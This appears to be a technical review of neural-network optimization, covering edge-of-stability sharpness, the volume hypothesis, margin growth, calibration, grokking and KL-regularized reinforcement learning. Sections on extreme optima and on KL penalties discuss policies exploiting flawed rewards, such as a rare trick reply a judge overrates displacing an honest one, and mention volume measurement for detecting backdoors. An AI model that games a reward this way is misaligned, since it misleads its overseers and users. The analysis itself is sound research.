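Training follows a smooth path once the swings are averaged out, with the loss falling steadily while the sharpness stays at the limit. The derivation is informal, but the predicted paths closely matched long training runs on several kinds of network. *Self-Stabilization* had already shown in 2022 that gradient descent in effect minimizes the loss under the constraint that the sharpness is at most 2/η. The constraint changes the path training takes, but the loss can keep falling in any direction that does not raise the sharpness.

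### The limit in language-model training

Practical training uses batches and Adam, and both change which curvature the limit applies to. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that training with batches can become unstable even when the sharpness of the full loss is below 2/η, because stability depends on batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that, with η = 0.01, batch sharpness clustered near 2/η = 200 for three different batch sizes.

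Adam rescales the step for each weight, so its limit applies to the curvature after that rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives this higher limit as 2/η multiplied by (1 + β)/(1 − β), where β controls how long past gradients affect Adam's steps. With the common value of β = 0.9, the limit is 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the rescaled sharpness stays at the limit.

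In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model runs, with up to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at various learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation began to diverge at almost exactly the learning rate in use. This match disappeared when batches were small or after the learning rate had fallen far enough. Some runs with very high learning rates trained at about ten times the estimated limit and ended with a higher loss, so training can continue past the limit. The team also found slightly negative curvature throughout pretraining, so the weights were never at a true minimum.

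The learning-rate schedule largely determines how sharp a solution can be. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that language models start in sharp regions and move to flatter ones, which is why engineers raise the learning rate gradually at the start. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that the rescaled sharpness rises when the learning rate falls later in training. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold, as NVIDIA did in its Nemotron run, raises the limit on sharpness a hundredfold. A solution that is too sharp to be stable for most of a run may therefore become stable at the end, if training has already brought the weights close to it.

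### One function, many sharpnesses

Even if a strict limit on sharpness excluded some weight settings, other settings might produce the same behaviour. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* by rescaling weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but changes the curvature. By choosing the factor, they could make almost any minimum as sharp as they liked.

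For example, suppose a network computes v × ReLU(w × input) and should output 1 for the input 1, with the loss ½(vw − 1)². All positive v and w whose product is 1 fit perfectly and produce the same function. The sharpness at each of these solutions is v² + w².

| w | v | Sharpness | Stable at η = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.05 | 400 | No |

Dinh and colleagues concluded that sharpness alone cannot explain which networks generalize. Ordinary geometric volume has a similar problem. The rescaled copies of a network form a connected, unbounded region, and every minimum they considered therefore has infinite volume. Local volume avoids this because the initialization distribution gives almost no probability to very large weights.

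Despite this objection, the stability limit can still exclude a behaviour, but only if even the flattest network that produces it is too sharp. If the same small network had to output 300 instead of 1, the product vw would have to be 300, and v² + w² would be at least 600. At η = 0.01, gradient descent cannot settle on any weights that compute that function. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) derives lower bounds of this type for deep networks without nonlinearities, and the bounds grow with depth. Extreme behaviours may or may not tend to require such sharp networks, and an output of 300 might be exactly what the designers wanted.

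### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, training mostly finds the solutions that fill the most weight space. Its supporters use it to explain why networks that could memorize anything usually generalize. On this view, most weight settings that fit the training data compute simple functions that also work on new data, so almost any method of fitting the data will find one of these functions.

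Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data, each from a new random start. They stopped training each network once it fitted all the training examples, then recorded how it labelled a test set. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each labelling. The estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The labellings that SGD found most often were also the most probable under random weights, and they tended to be simple and accurate. The estimates relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and all the tasks had two classes.

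A more direct test uses no gradients. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew random weights repeatedly until a network got every training example right. On very simple tasks, these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. However, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that making networks wider improved the solutions SGD found but not the random ones. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that in matrix factorization, a simplified model, random solutions generalize worse as width increases and are inferior to those found by gradient descent.

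Guessing is feasible only with tiny datasets, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples with a method from statistical physics. The method takes a random walk through the weight settings, steering away from accuracy levels it has already visited often, to estimate how many settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. For the basic network, the table compares the test accuracy of the most common kind of perfect fit with that of the solutions gradient descent found.

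| Training images | Digits, random fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank with more data in most of the networks tested, but it did not vanish. Volume therefore seems to explain a good part of which solutions training finds, especially with more data, while gradient descent adds a further bias. Extrapolating from 600 images to trillions of tokens is speculative.

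Solutions in regions of small volume can also be good. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared networks trained on 60 digit images with networks trained on all 60,000. Both kinds fit the 60 images, but the first classified 67.5% of new images correctly and the second 97.7%. Measured by the loss on the 60 images, the better networks lay in much smaller regions, and training on 60 images never found them. A bias toward large regions thus kept training from reaching these better solutions. Networks trained on additional mislabelled images also lay in small regions, so most small regions probably contain bad solutions.

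Training can also move from a large region to a smaller one. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500, the training loss hardly changed, but the region's volume shrank steadily and test accuracy rose greatly. They add that many small regions with similar behaviour can together take up a lot of space, so the size of any one region does not determine how likely that behaviour is.

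### How small a trained network's region is

Scherlis and Belrose measured local volume for larger networks in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). They counted a network with changed weights as equivalent to the trained one if the average KL divergence between their outputs was at most 0.01 nats. Starting from the trained weights, they searched along a random direction for the distance r at which the divergence reached that threshold. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the volume of the region of equivalent networks, which is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. They weighted each point by the initialization distribution to turn the volume into a probability.

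The exponent makes this average hard to estimate. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 0.001% further counts about 10¹³⁵ times as much. The average therefore depends almost entirely on rare directions in which it extends unusually far. Random sampling misses these, so the plain estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose sampled flatter directions more often, using Adam's running averages of the squared slopes to find them, and corrected for the uneven sampling. Their estimate is still much more likely to be too small than too large.

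For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a local volume of 1 in 10^360,000,000. The volume fell during training, which fits their interpretation that a smaller volume means the network contains more information.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to fit its training set while doing badly on a separate set of images. This overfitted network had a smaller local volume than a normally trained one. The difference appeared even when volume was measured on the training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably, and Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements will one day help to detect backdoors and other hidden behaviour. A small volume may make training less likely to find a solution than others that score equally well, but training easily reached the overfitted network once the loss included a term that rewarded doing badly on the separate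 images.

### Why a tiny volume does not make a network unreachable

An ordinary training run produced Pythia 31M, so a chance of 1 in 10^360,000,000 under random sampling does not prevent gradient descent from succeeding. A bowl-shaped loss with a million weights shows why. Suppose each weight starts somewhere between −1 and 1, the best value is 0, and a solution is acceptable if every weight is within 0.001 of it. A random draw succeeds with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ because it must get every weight right at once. Gradient descent has a separate slope for each weight, so it can improve them all in the same step. If each step removes 10% of the remaining distance, every weight is within the acceptable range after 66 steps, however many weights there are.

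The target region in this example is tiny, but every starting point leads to it. Scherlis and Belrose make the same distinction between a low-loss region and the set of weights from which training leads into it. They point out that the probability of SGD producing a behaviour corresponds almost exactly to the share of starting points that lead to it. That share is much harder to measure than local volume. The volume hypothesis is that the share and the local volume are correlated among solutions with similar losses, which can be true even though the absolute volumes are far too small for guessing to work.

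### Steering SGD into bad global minima

The starting point can greatly change how well a trained network classifies new images. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers on randomly labelled copies of the training images, then continued with plain SGD on the correct labels. A ResNet18 reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images both from this starting point and from a random one, but it classified only 56.0% of new images correctly after training on the random labels, compared with 84.8% from a random start.

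In the second stage, SGD changed the weights of the bad network only slightly. Relative to the size of the final weights, the distance from the random start to the network that had memorized random labels was about 0.9, and the distance from there to a perfect fit of the correct labels was only about 0.2. Networks that had memorized random labels were also about as far from their random starting points as good networks were, so distance cannot be what normally keeps SGD from reaching bad networks.

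With three ordinary training methods combined (randomly altered copies of the images, a penalty on large weights, and momentum), the network reached 95.3% accuracy from either start. Any one of the three recovered most of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that these methods affect not only which of several equally well-fitting solutions training reaches, but also the path it takes while still far from any solution.

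This is a counterexample to the idea that SGD by itself reliably prevents bad solutions. It is weaker evidence that such solutions are common in practice, because the bad starting point was deliberate and standard methods removed its effect. Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pretrained network, so the solutions that matter there are the ones training can reach from that network.

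### Isolated behaviour and isolated weights

A behaviour with few high-scoring neighbours need not come from weights with few high-scoring neighbours. This weakens a reassuring argument that gradient training should miss extreme optima and find something more ordinary. The argument rests on two premises: almost every other behaviour scores worse than an extreme optimum, and gradient training favours broad regions.

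Suppose a reward gives 1 point for one particular string of 100 tokens and nothing for any other reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of that length, and changing a single token loses the whole reward, so the optimal behaviour is about as isolated as it could be. Yet a network that always produces this string is simple to represent, because it can ignore the prompt. Dinh and colleagues note in passing that setting a whole layer's weights to zero turns their networks into constant functions. A language model would still need to track its position in the string.

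The region around such a network can also be broad. If the right token at each position scores 30 nats above every alternative, the chance of an error anywhere in the string is about one in a million. If a change in the weights cut all of these margins to 25 nats, that chance would rise to about 1 in 7,000, and the average reward would barely change. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues observed a similar effect in classifiers trained with log loss. Sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss curves very little once the margins are large.

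Conversely, a solution that behaves in an ordinary way can be too sharp for gradient descent to stay at, as with w = 20 and v = 0.05 in the small ReLU network above when η = 0.01. How unusual a behaviour is therefore does not determine how narrow its region is.

If volume favours simple functions, as the experiments of Mingard and colleagues suggest, it may favour some extreme optima over the behaviour that designers want. Specifying the 100-token string takes about 1,700 bits, and a policy that answers every question helpfully needs far more information. Under a flawed reward that scores the two equally, the policy that outputs the string would probably have the larger local volume. This is an extrapolation, because the volume experiments covered classifiers and one pretrained language model, and none measured a policy trained to exploit a reward. It also assumes random starting weights,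 whereas a pretrained model already contains most of what a helpful policy needs.

The volume argument is more reassuring about extreme behaviour that is complicated, such as acting normally on nearly all inputs and very differently on a few. Such a network must represent both the normal behaviour and the exception, so its region should be smaller, as it was for the overfitted classifier. Even then, the smaller region is a disadvantage only if the exception earns no extra reward.

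Reinforcement learning would be unlikely to reach the 100-token string because the policy would almost certainly never sample it, however wide the region of weight space that produces it. A reward of one point per exclamation mark removes this obstacle, because each additional mark raises the reward slightly.

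## What continued training does after every example is fitted

Under log loss, a classifier that gets every training example right still has some loss, because finite weights never give the right answer a probability of exactly 1. Training therefore keeps changing the network after it has stopped making mistakes on the training set.

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the best wrong answer's score. With two possible answers and a margin of m, the probability assigned to the wrong answer is 1/(1 + eᵐ), and the log loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is above zero for every finite m.

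Suppose the network has a single weight w, and the margin on its only example is w. The loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + eʷ) as w rises. If the steps are very small and time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, then

dw/dt = 1/(1 + eʷ), which gives w + eʷ = t + 1 when w starts at 0

For large t, the weight w is close to ln t and the stated chance of error is close to 1/t. The weight is about 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million. It grows without limit but would take about 3 × 10⁴³ units to reach 100.

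A weight penalty stops the weight from growing indefinitely. Adding ½λw² to the loss with λ = 0.0001 pulls the weight back toward zero at a rate of 0.0001w. This pull balances the upward push from the original loss near w = 7.2, where the model's predicted chance of error is 0.07%. Making the penalty ten times weaker raises the balance point only to about 9.3.

Contradictory data also stop w from growing indefinitely. If the same input has one answer three times in four and another answer the rest of the time, the loss is lowest at w = ln 3, or about 1.1, where the model's predicted probability for the more common answer is 75%. Pretraining text contains many such cases. Unlimited growth occurs when training can fit every example, as with many passes over a small labelled dataset.

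### Which direction the weights take

Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 10 makes it more confident but leaves its answers unchanged. The answers depend only on the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent takes when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. They proved that

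w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. Here ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, the shortest list of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Geometrically, it puts the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The result holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough, although nothing in the loss mentions margins.

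This happens because nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins as the weights grow. An example with a large margin m contributes a slope proportional to about e⁻ᵐ, so an example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. The weights accumulate all the updates, and their growth eventually outweighs the starting point and the early updates. Their direction therefore becomes a positive combination of the examples with the smallest margins, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

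A small case shows how slow this is. Suppose a model has two weights and two training examples, with margins of 2w₁ and w₂. The shortest weights that give both examples a margin of 1 are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, so the ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 2. After the first step from zero, the ratio is only 0.5, because the first example, the easier one, has the larger input.

| Time | Total loss | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ |
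|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 | 6.9 | 1.66 |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 | 13.8 | 1.82 |
| 10¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 14.5 | 27.6 | 1.90 |
| Limit | 0 | infinite | infinite | 2 |

Between time 1,000 and time one million, the loss falls a thousandfold, but the ratio's distance from 2 falls by only about half. Soudry and colleagues proved that for almost all datasets, the direction's distance from its limit shrinks as 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t.

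### Deeper networks and other optimizers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theorem to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᴸ. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms (constants added at each layer) have this property. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the margin, divided by the length of the weight vector raised to the power L, never decreases. Because the layers multiply, the weights grow only as the L-th root of ln t. For example, with three equal weights multiplied together, an output of 13.8 needs weights of only 2.4.

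The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case. Any direction the weights converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but a direction that is only locally optimal can satisfy them too. The margin also grew slowly in Lyu and Li's experiments on handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the normalized margin of a small network was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. They also found that longer training made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the images.

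Which weights have the largest margin depends on how one measures their size. Gradient descent favours the largest margin among weights of a given Euclidean length. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam, with a suitably decaying learning rate, favours the largest margin when size is measured by the largest single weight. For an idealized Muon, size is measured by the most that any weight matrix can stretch an input. Both results assume that the direction of the weights converges.

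Implementation details can undo these preferences. In practice, Muon only approximates its idealized step, and it divides the gradient by the gradient's size plus a small constant. Late in training the gradient is tiny compared with that constant, so the step becomes nearly proportional to the gradient. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that practical Muon therefore ends up in the same direction as gradient descent on separable linear problems. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches gradient descent's separator when it processes one example at a time, but a different separator when it processes all the data at once.

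Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *Watch Your Step* that when Adam trains a linear network with more than two layers at a constant learning rate, the final direction of the weights depends on their starting values, and no ordinary measure of weight size predicts it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average, and large gradients early in training permanently fix the relative sizes of these averages.

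The margin also grows much faster under Adam than under gradient descent. Adam's division largely compensates for the shrinking slopes, so the loss falls exponentially and the margin rises by roughly −½ ln β₂ per step, where β₂ sets how long past squared slopes affect Adam's steps. With the common default of 0.999, the margin rises by 0.0005 per step, and the loss falls a thousandfold every 13,800 steps. In the one-weight example, each successive thousandfold drop takes gradient descent a thousand times as long as the last. The logarithmic growth seen under gradient descent is therefore not a general property of training. The theory leaves out the small constant ε that Adam adds to the divisor, which eventually slows the growth in practice.

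### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes without a weight penalty. Between pass 400 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, and the length of the last layer's weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but their log loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. A misclassified image has a negative margin, and larger weights make it more negative. For example, doubling the weights of a linear classifier changes a margin of −2 to −4 and raises the loss on that image from 2.1 to 4.0.

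A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image networks of the time were badly overconfident. In one run on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test images got worse. Weaker weight decay made calibration worse. On most datasets, dividing all the network's scores by a single number chosen on held-out data corrected the probabilities surprisingly well. This correction changes no answers, which suggests that much of the overconfidence came from scores that were too large overall.

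Recent networks show the same pattern when they train repeatedly on a limited dataset. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked an image network that was best calibrated at pass 60 of 200. After that, its accuracy improved only marginally, while its confidence on the images it had been unsure of rose almost to the level of its confidence on the others. A vision transformer and a language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, also became less calibrated after an early optimum. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme case in a small image network trained with the optimizer Muon, which gave it unusually large margins in training. The network was almost perfectly calibrated on the training images but severely overconfident on new ones.

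Language-model pretraining mostly avoids this problem. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, summarize research in which models trained for a single pass over a large dataset were often well calibrated, then lost that calibration in fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can shift considerably from one pass to the next during fine-tuning, so the change is not always steady. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base models and attributes the difference to post-training. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, so long supervised training may not be the main cause of that difference.

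### Rounding errors and delayed generalization

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The standard formula for log loss adds e⁻ᵐ to 1, where m is the margin, so once the margin passes about 16.6, the computed loss and the slope that would raise the correct answer's score are both exactly zero. In the 16-bit format bf16, this happens at a margin of only 5.5.

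These limits matter in experiments on "grokking", or delayed generalization, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new examples right. A typical task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 40% of all possible pairs. After the networks had fitted these, most of the gradient pointed along the existing weights, particularly in the last layers. Updates in that direction scaled up the scores and lowered the loss without changing any answers. Without weight decay, the scores grew until rounding stopped the learning, sometimes before the networks had improved on new pairs.

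Two interventions support this explanation. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly avoided the rounding errors, and the networks then generalized without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. Removing the part of the gradient that points along the weights eliminated the delay before generalization, and a small transformer learning subtraction then got every new pair right within 400 steps. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay usually leads to grokking because it opposes the same growth in scale. Their evidence comes mainly from small networks on artificial tasks, and they leave open how far the explanation extends to networks with bias terms and shortcuts between layers.

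*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrote the loss so that it no longer rounds to zero. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, accuracy on new examples under the standard loss was 61% when the margin reached 16.6. The training loss then spiked, and accuracy fell to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

With the corrected loss, margins still stopped growing when Adam was combined with weight decay. Adam's steps stay near full size while the slopes are much larger than ε, and shrink once the slopes are much smaller than ε. Weight decay pulls the other way, so the margin should settle near ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸. Barron and colleagues measured 17.9. With ε at 10⁻¹², they predicted 27.6 and measured 27.4. Without weight decay, margins kept rising past these values. At a margin of 18.4, the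 model assigns a probability of about one in 100 million to being wrong. Barron and colleagues note that such margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

### When the drift amounts to an extreme solution

If a system simply gives its highest-scoring answer, scaling up the scores does not change what it does. Its weights can therefore grow without limit without causing the runaway optimization that the edge instantiation argument describes. Further training can also reduce the loss very little, since a loss of 0.001 can fall by at most another 0.001.

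Growth in scale does change behaviour that depends on the probabilities. Suppose a hospital's system passes a case to a doctor whenever its estimated chance of error is above 1%. A diagnosis with a margin of 2 has an estimated chance of error of 12%, so a doctor sees it. If further training triples every score, the margin becomes 6 and that chance falls to 0.25%, so the system handles the case alone, even though its diagnosis is the same and no more likely to be right. Similarly, after its scores tripled, a language model that samples its replies would almost never give an alternative that it used to give 12% of the time.

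Changes in direction can alter the answers themselves. These changes are bounded because the direction approaches a limit, but they can still be large. In the two-weight example, most of the turning happens early. In the grokking experiments, however, networks went from failing on new pairs to getting them all right long after training accuracy had stopped changing. The image experiments of Soudry and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues also showed late improvements, though smaller ones.

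Late training could also do harm, because it concentrates on the hardest examples, which may include the designers' mistakes. Suppose a network has fitted 1,000 correctly labelled examples with a margin of 10 each and one mislabelled example with a margin of 2. When all the margins were zero, the mislabelled example supplied 0.1% of the total slope on the scores. It now supplies 72%, and if all the margins double it will supply more than 99.9%. Further training then adjusts the network almost entirely to fit the wrong label. The effect on its answers to other inputs depends on how similar they are to the mislabelled one, and weight decay or stopping earlier would limit it.

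## Matching a distribution compared with maximizing a reward

When an input has several possible answers, log loss is lowest when the model gives each one its probability in the data. Maximizing a reward has a very different optimum. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the replies in the data. A reward function scores them 0, 1 and 1.1.

Write p for the data distribution and q for the model's distribution. The expected log loss is the average of −ln q(y) over replies y drawn from p. Since −ln q(y) equals −ln p(y) + ln(p(y)/q(y)), the average splits into two parts:

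expected log loss = entropy of p + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy is the average of −ln p(y). It is 0.90 nats here and doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero only when q equals p, so a model that perfectly optimizes log loss reproduces the whole data distribution rather than only its most extreme member. It gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gave C 98% of the time, and A and B 1% each, would have a loss of 4.15 nats.

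### What reward maximization returns

A policy's average reward in this example is the probability of B plus 1.1 times the probability of C. Moving 1% of the probability from B to C raises the average by 0.001, so the policy that maximizes it always gives C. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy explored perfectly. Putting any probability on a worse reply lowers the average reward.

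A KL penalty changes the optimum. Let the reference policy π_ref be the data distribution, and let β set the strength of the penalty:

J(π) = average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy follows in three steps.

1. Define π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
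3. Substitute this for the reward in J. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when the last KL divergence is zero, which happens when π = π\*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

With β = 1, the three replies get weights of 0.6, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.1 × e^1.1 = 0.300. Dividing each weight by the sum, 1.716, gives the second row of the table.

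| Objective | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Reward, β = 1 | 35.0% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | 0.005% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Reward, β = 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Reward, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.10 | 2.30 |

Most of the improvement in reward comes from dropping A. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average reward by only 0.05, but it more than doubles the KL divergence and eliminates B. If B is an honest answer and C is a rare trick that the judge slightly overrates, all the harm comes from this last reduction in β.

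### Why weak penalties leave few replies

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a loss of variety is what this objective asks for, so better optimization will not cure it. They compare two replies under the optimal policy, where Z cancels:

ln(π\*(C)/π\*(B)) = ln(π_ref(C)/π_ref(B)) + (r(C) − r(B))/β

B starts out three times as likely as C, a lead of 1.10 nats. C's extra reward of 0.1 cancels that lead when β = 0.1/1.10, or about 0.091, and C becomes the more likely reply when β is any lower. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same reward difference multiplies C's probability relative to B's by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³.

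Equal rewards avoid this blow-up, but they don't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one. If B and C both scored 1, as two correct solutions to a maths problem would, B would remain three times as likely as C at every β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because the optimal policy gives some probability to every output that the reference policy can produce. This is formally true, but at β = 0.01 A's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁷, so A would never be sampled in practice.

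GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion weights to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer. In most of them it was 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula explains only part of this result. Under the formula, the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so any run that settled on 2 had moved away from its optimum, presumably because of chance in sampling.

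A remedy called MARA changes the rewards so that all good replies are equally likely at the optimum. It takes the good reply with the highest probability under the reference policy and gives every other good reply a bonus of β times the gap between their log-probabilities under that policy. In the example with β = 0.1, B keeps its reward of 1 and C gets 1 + 0.1 × ln 3, or 1.11, which leaves each with about half the probability. With MARA, many runs on the integer task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

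### Forward and reverse KL

Minimizing log loss and maximizing KL-regularized reward both minimize a KL divergence between the model and a target distribution, but in opposite directions. Minimizing log loss minimizes the forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the target's outputs. Step 3 above shows that maximizing the regularized reward minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π\*), which averages over the policy's own outputs.

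The direction matters when the model cannot match the target exactly. We can compare two imperfect models whose target is the optimum for β = 0.1.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives B | infinite | 0.65 |
| Gives A, B and C equally often | 0.41 | 2.68 |

Forward KL penalizes the first model for never giving C, which the target gives almost half the time. Reverse KL mainly penalizes the second model for giving A, which the target almost never does. This is why forward KL is usually said to cover all the modes (the separate clusters of likely outputs), while reverse KL concentrates on some of them. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that this holds for restricted models. A flexible enough model can bring either divergence to zero, and then the shape of the target determines how varied the outputs are.

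In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested how the two directions of KL affect a model's ability to keep old skills while learning a new task. In a simulation, the target was a pair of bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They measured the model's overlap with each curve on a scale from 0 to 1. Once overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, they compared how much overlap with the old curve the model had lost. A model with a single bell curve lost 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the usual summary suggests. A model with two curves lost 0.12 under forward KL but less under reverse KL, which moved one curve to the new task and left the other largely intact.

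Language models behaved like the two-curve model. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic task in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model raised accuracy on the task by 25.5 percentage points but lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy on the task by 60.4 points and average accuracy on the other tasks by 0.5. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests, so they attribute the difference between the two methods to training on the model's own samples.

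The result limits what we can conclude from the log-loss decomposition. The fine-tuning data covered only the new task, so a model could fit it perfectly and still lose all its other abilities.

### Objectives in between

Several recent methods combine the two approaches. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called MaxRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards maximizes the average over questions of p, the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. MaxRL instead aims to maximize the average of ln p, which is the same as minimizing log loss on success. The slope of ln p is 1/p times the slope of p, so a question with a pass rate of 1% gets a weight of 100 and one with a pass rate of 50% gets a weight of 2.

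A limited number of samples can only approximate this, because a question that the model never solves provides no update. MaxRL relies on the series

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

where (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. The first term alone gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and the full series gives ln p. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with N attempts per question, averaging the updates over only the successful attempts follows the gradient of the first N terms. The weight on a question is then (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p. With 16 attempts, that is about 15 for the 1% question and still about 2 for the 50% question.

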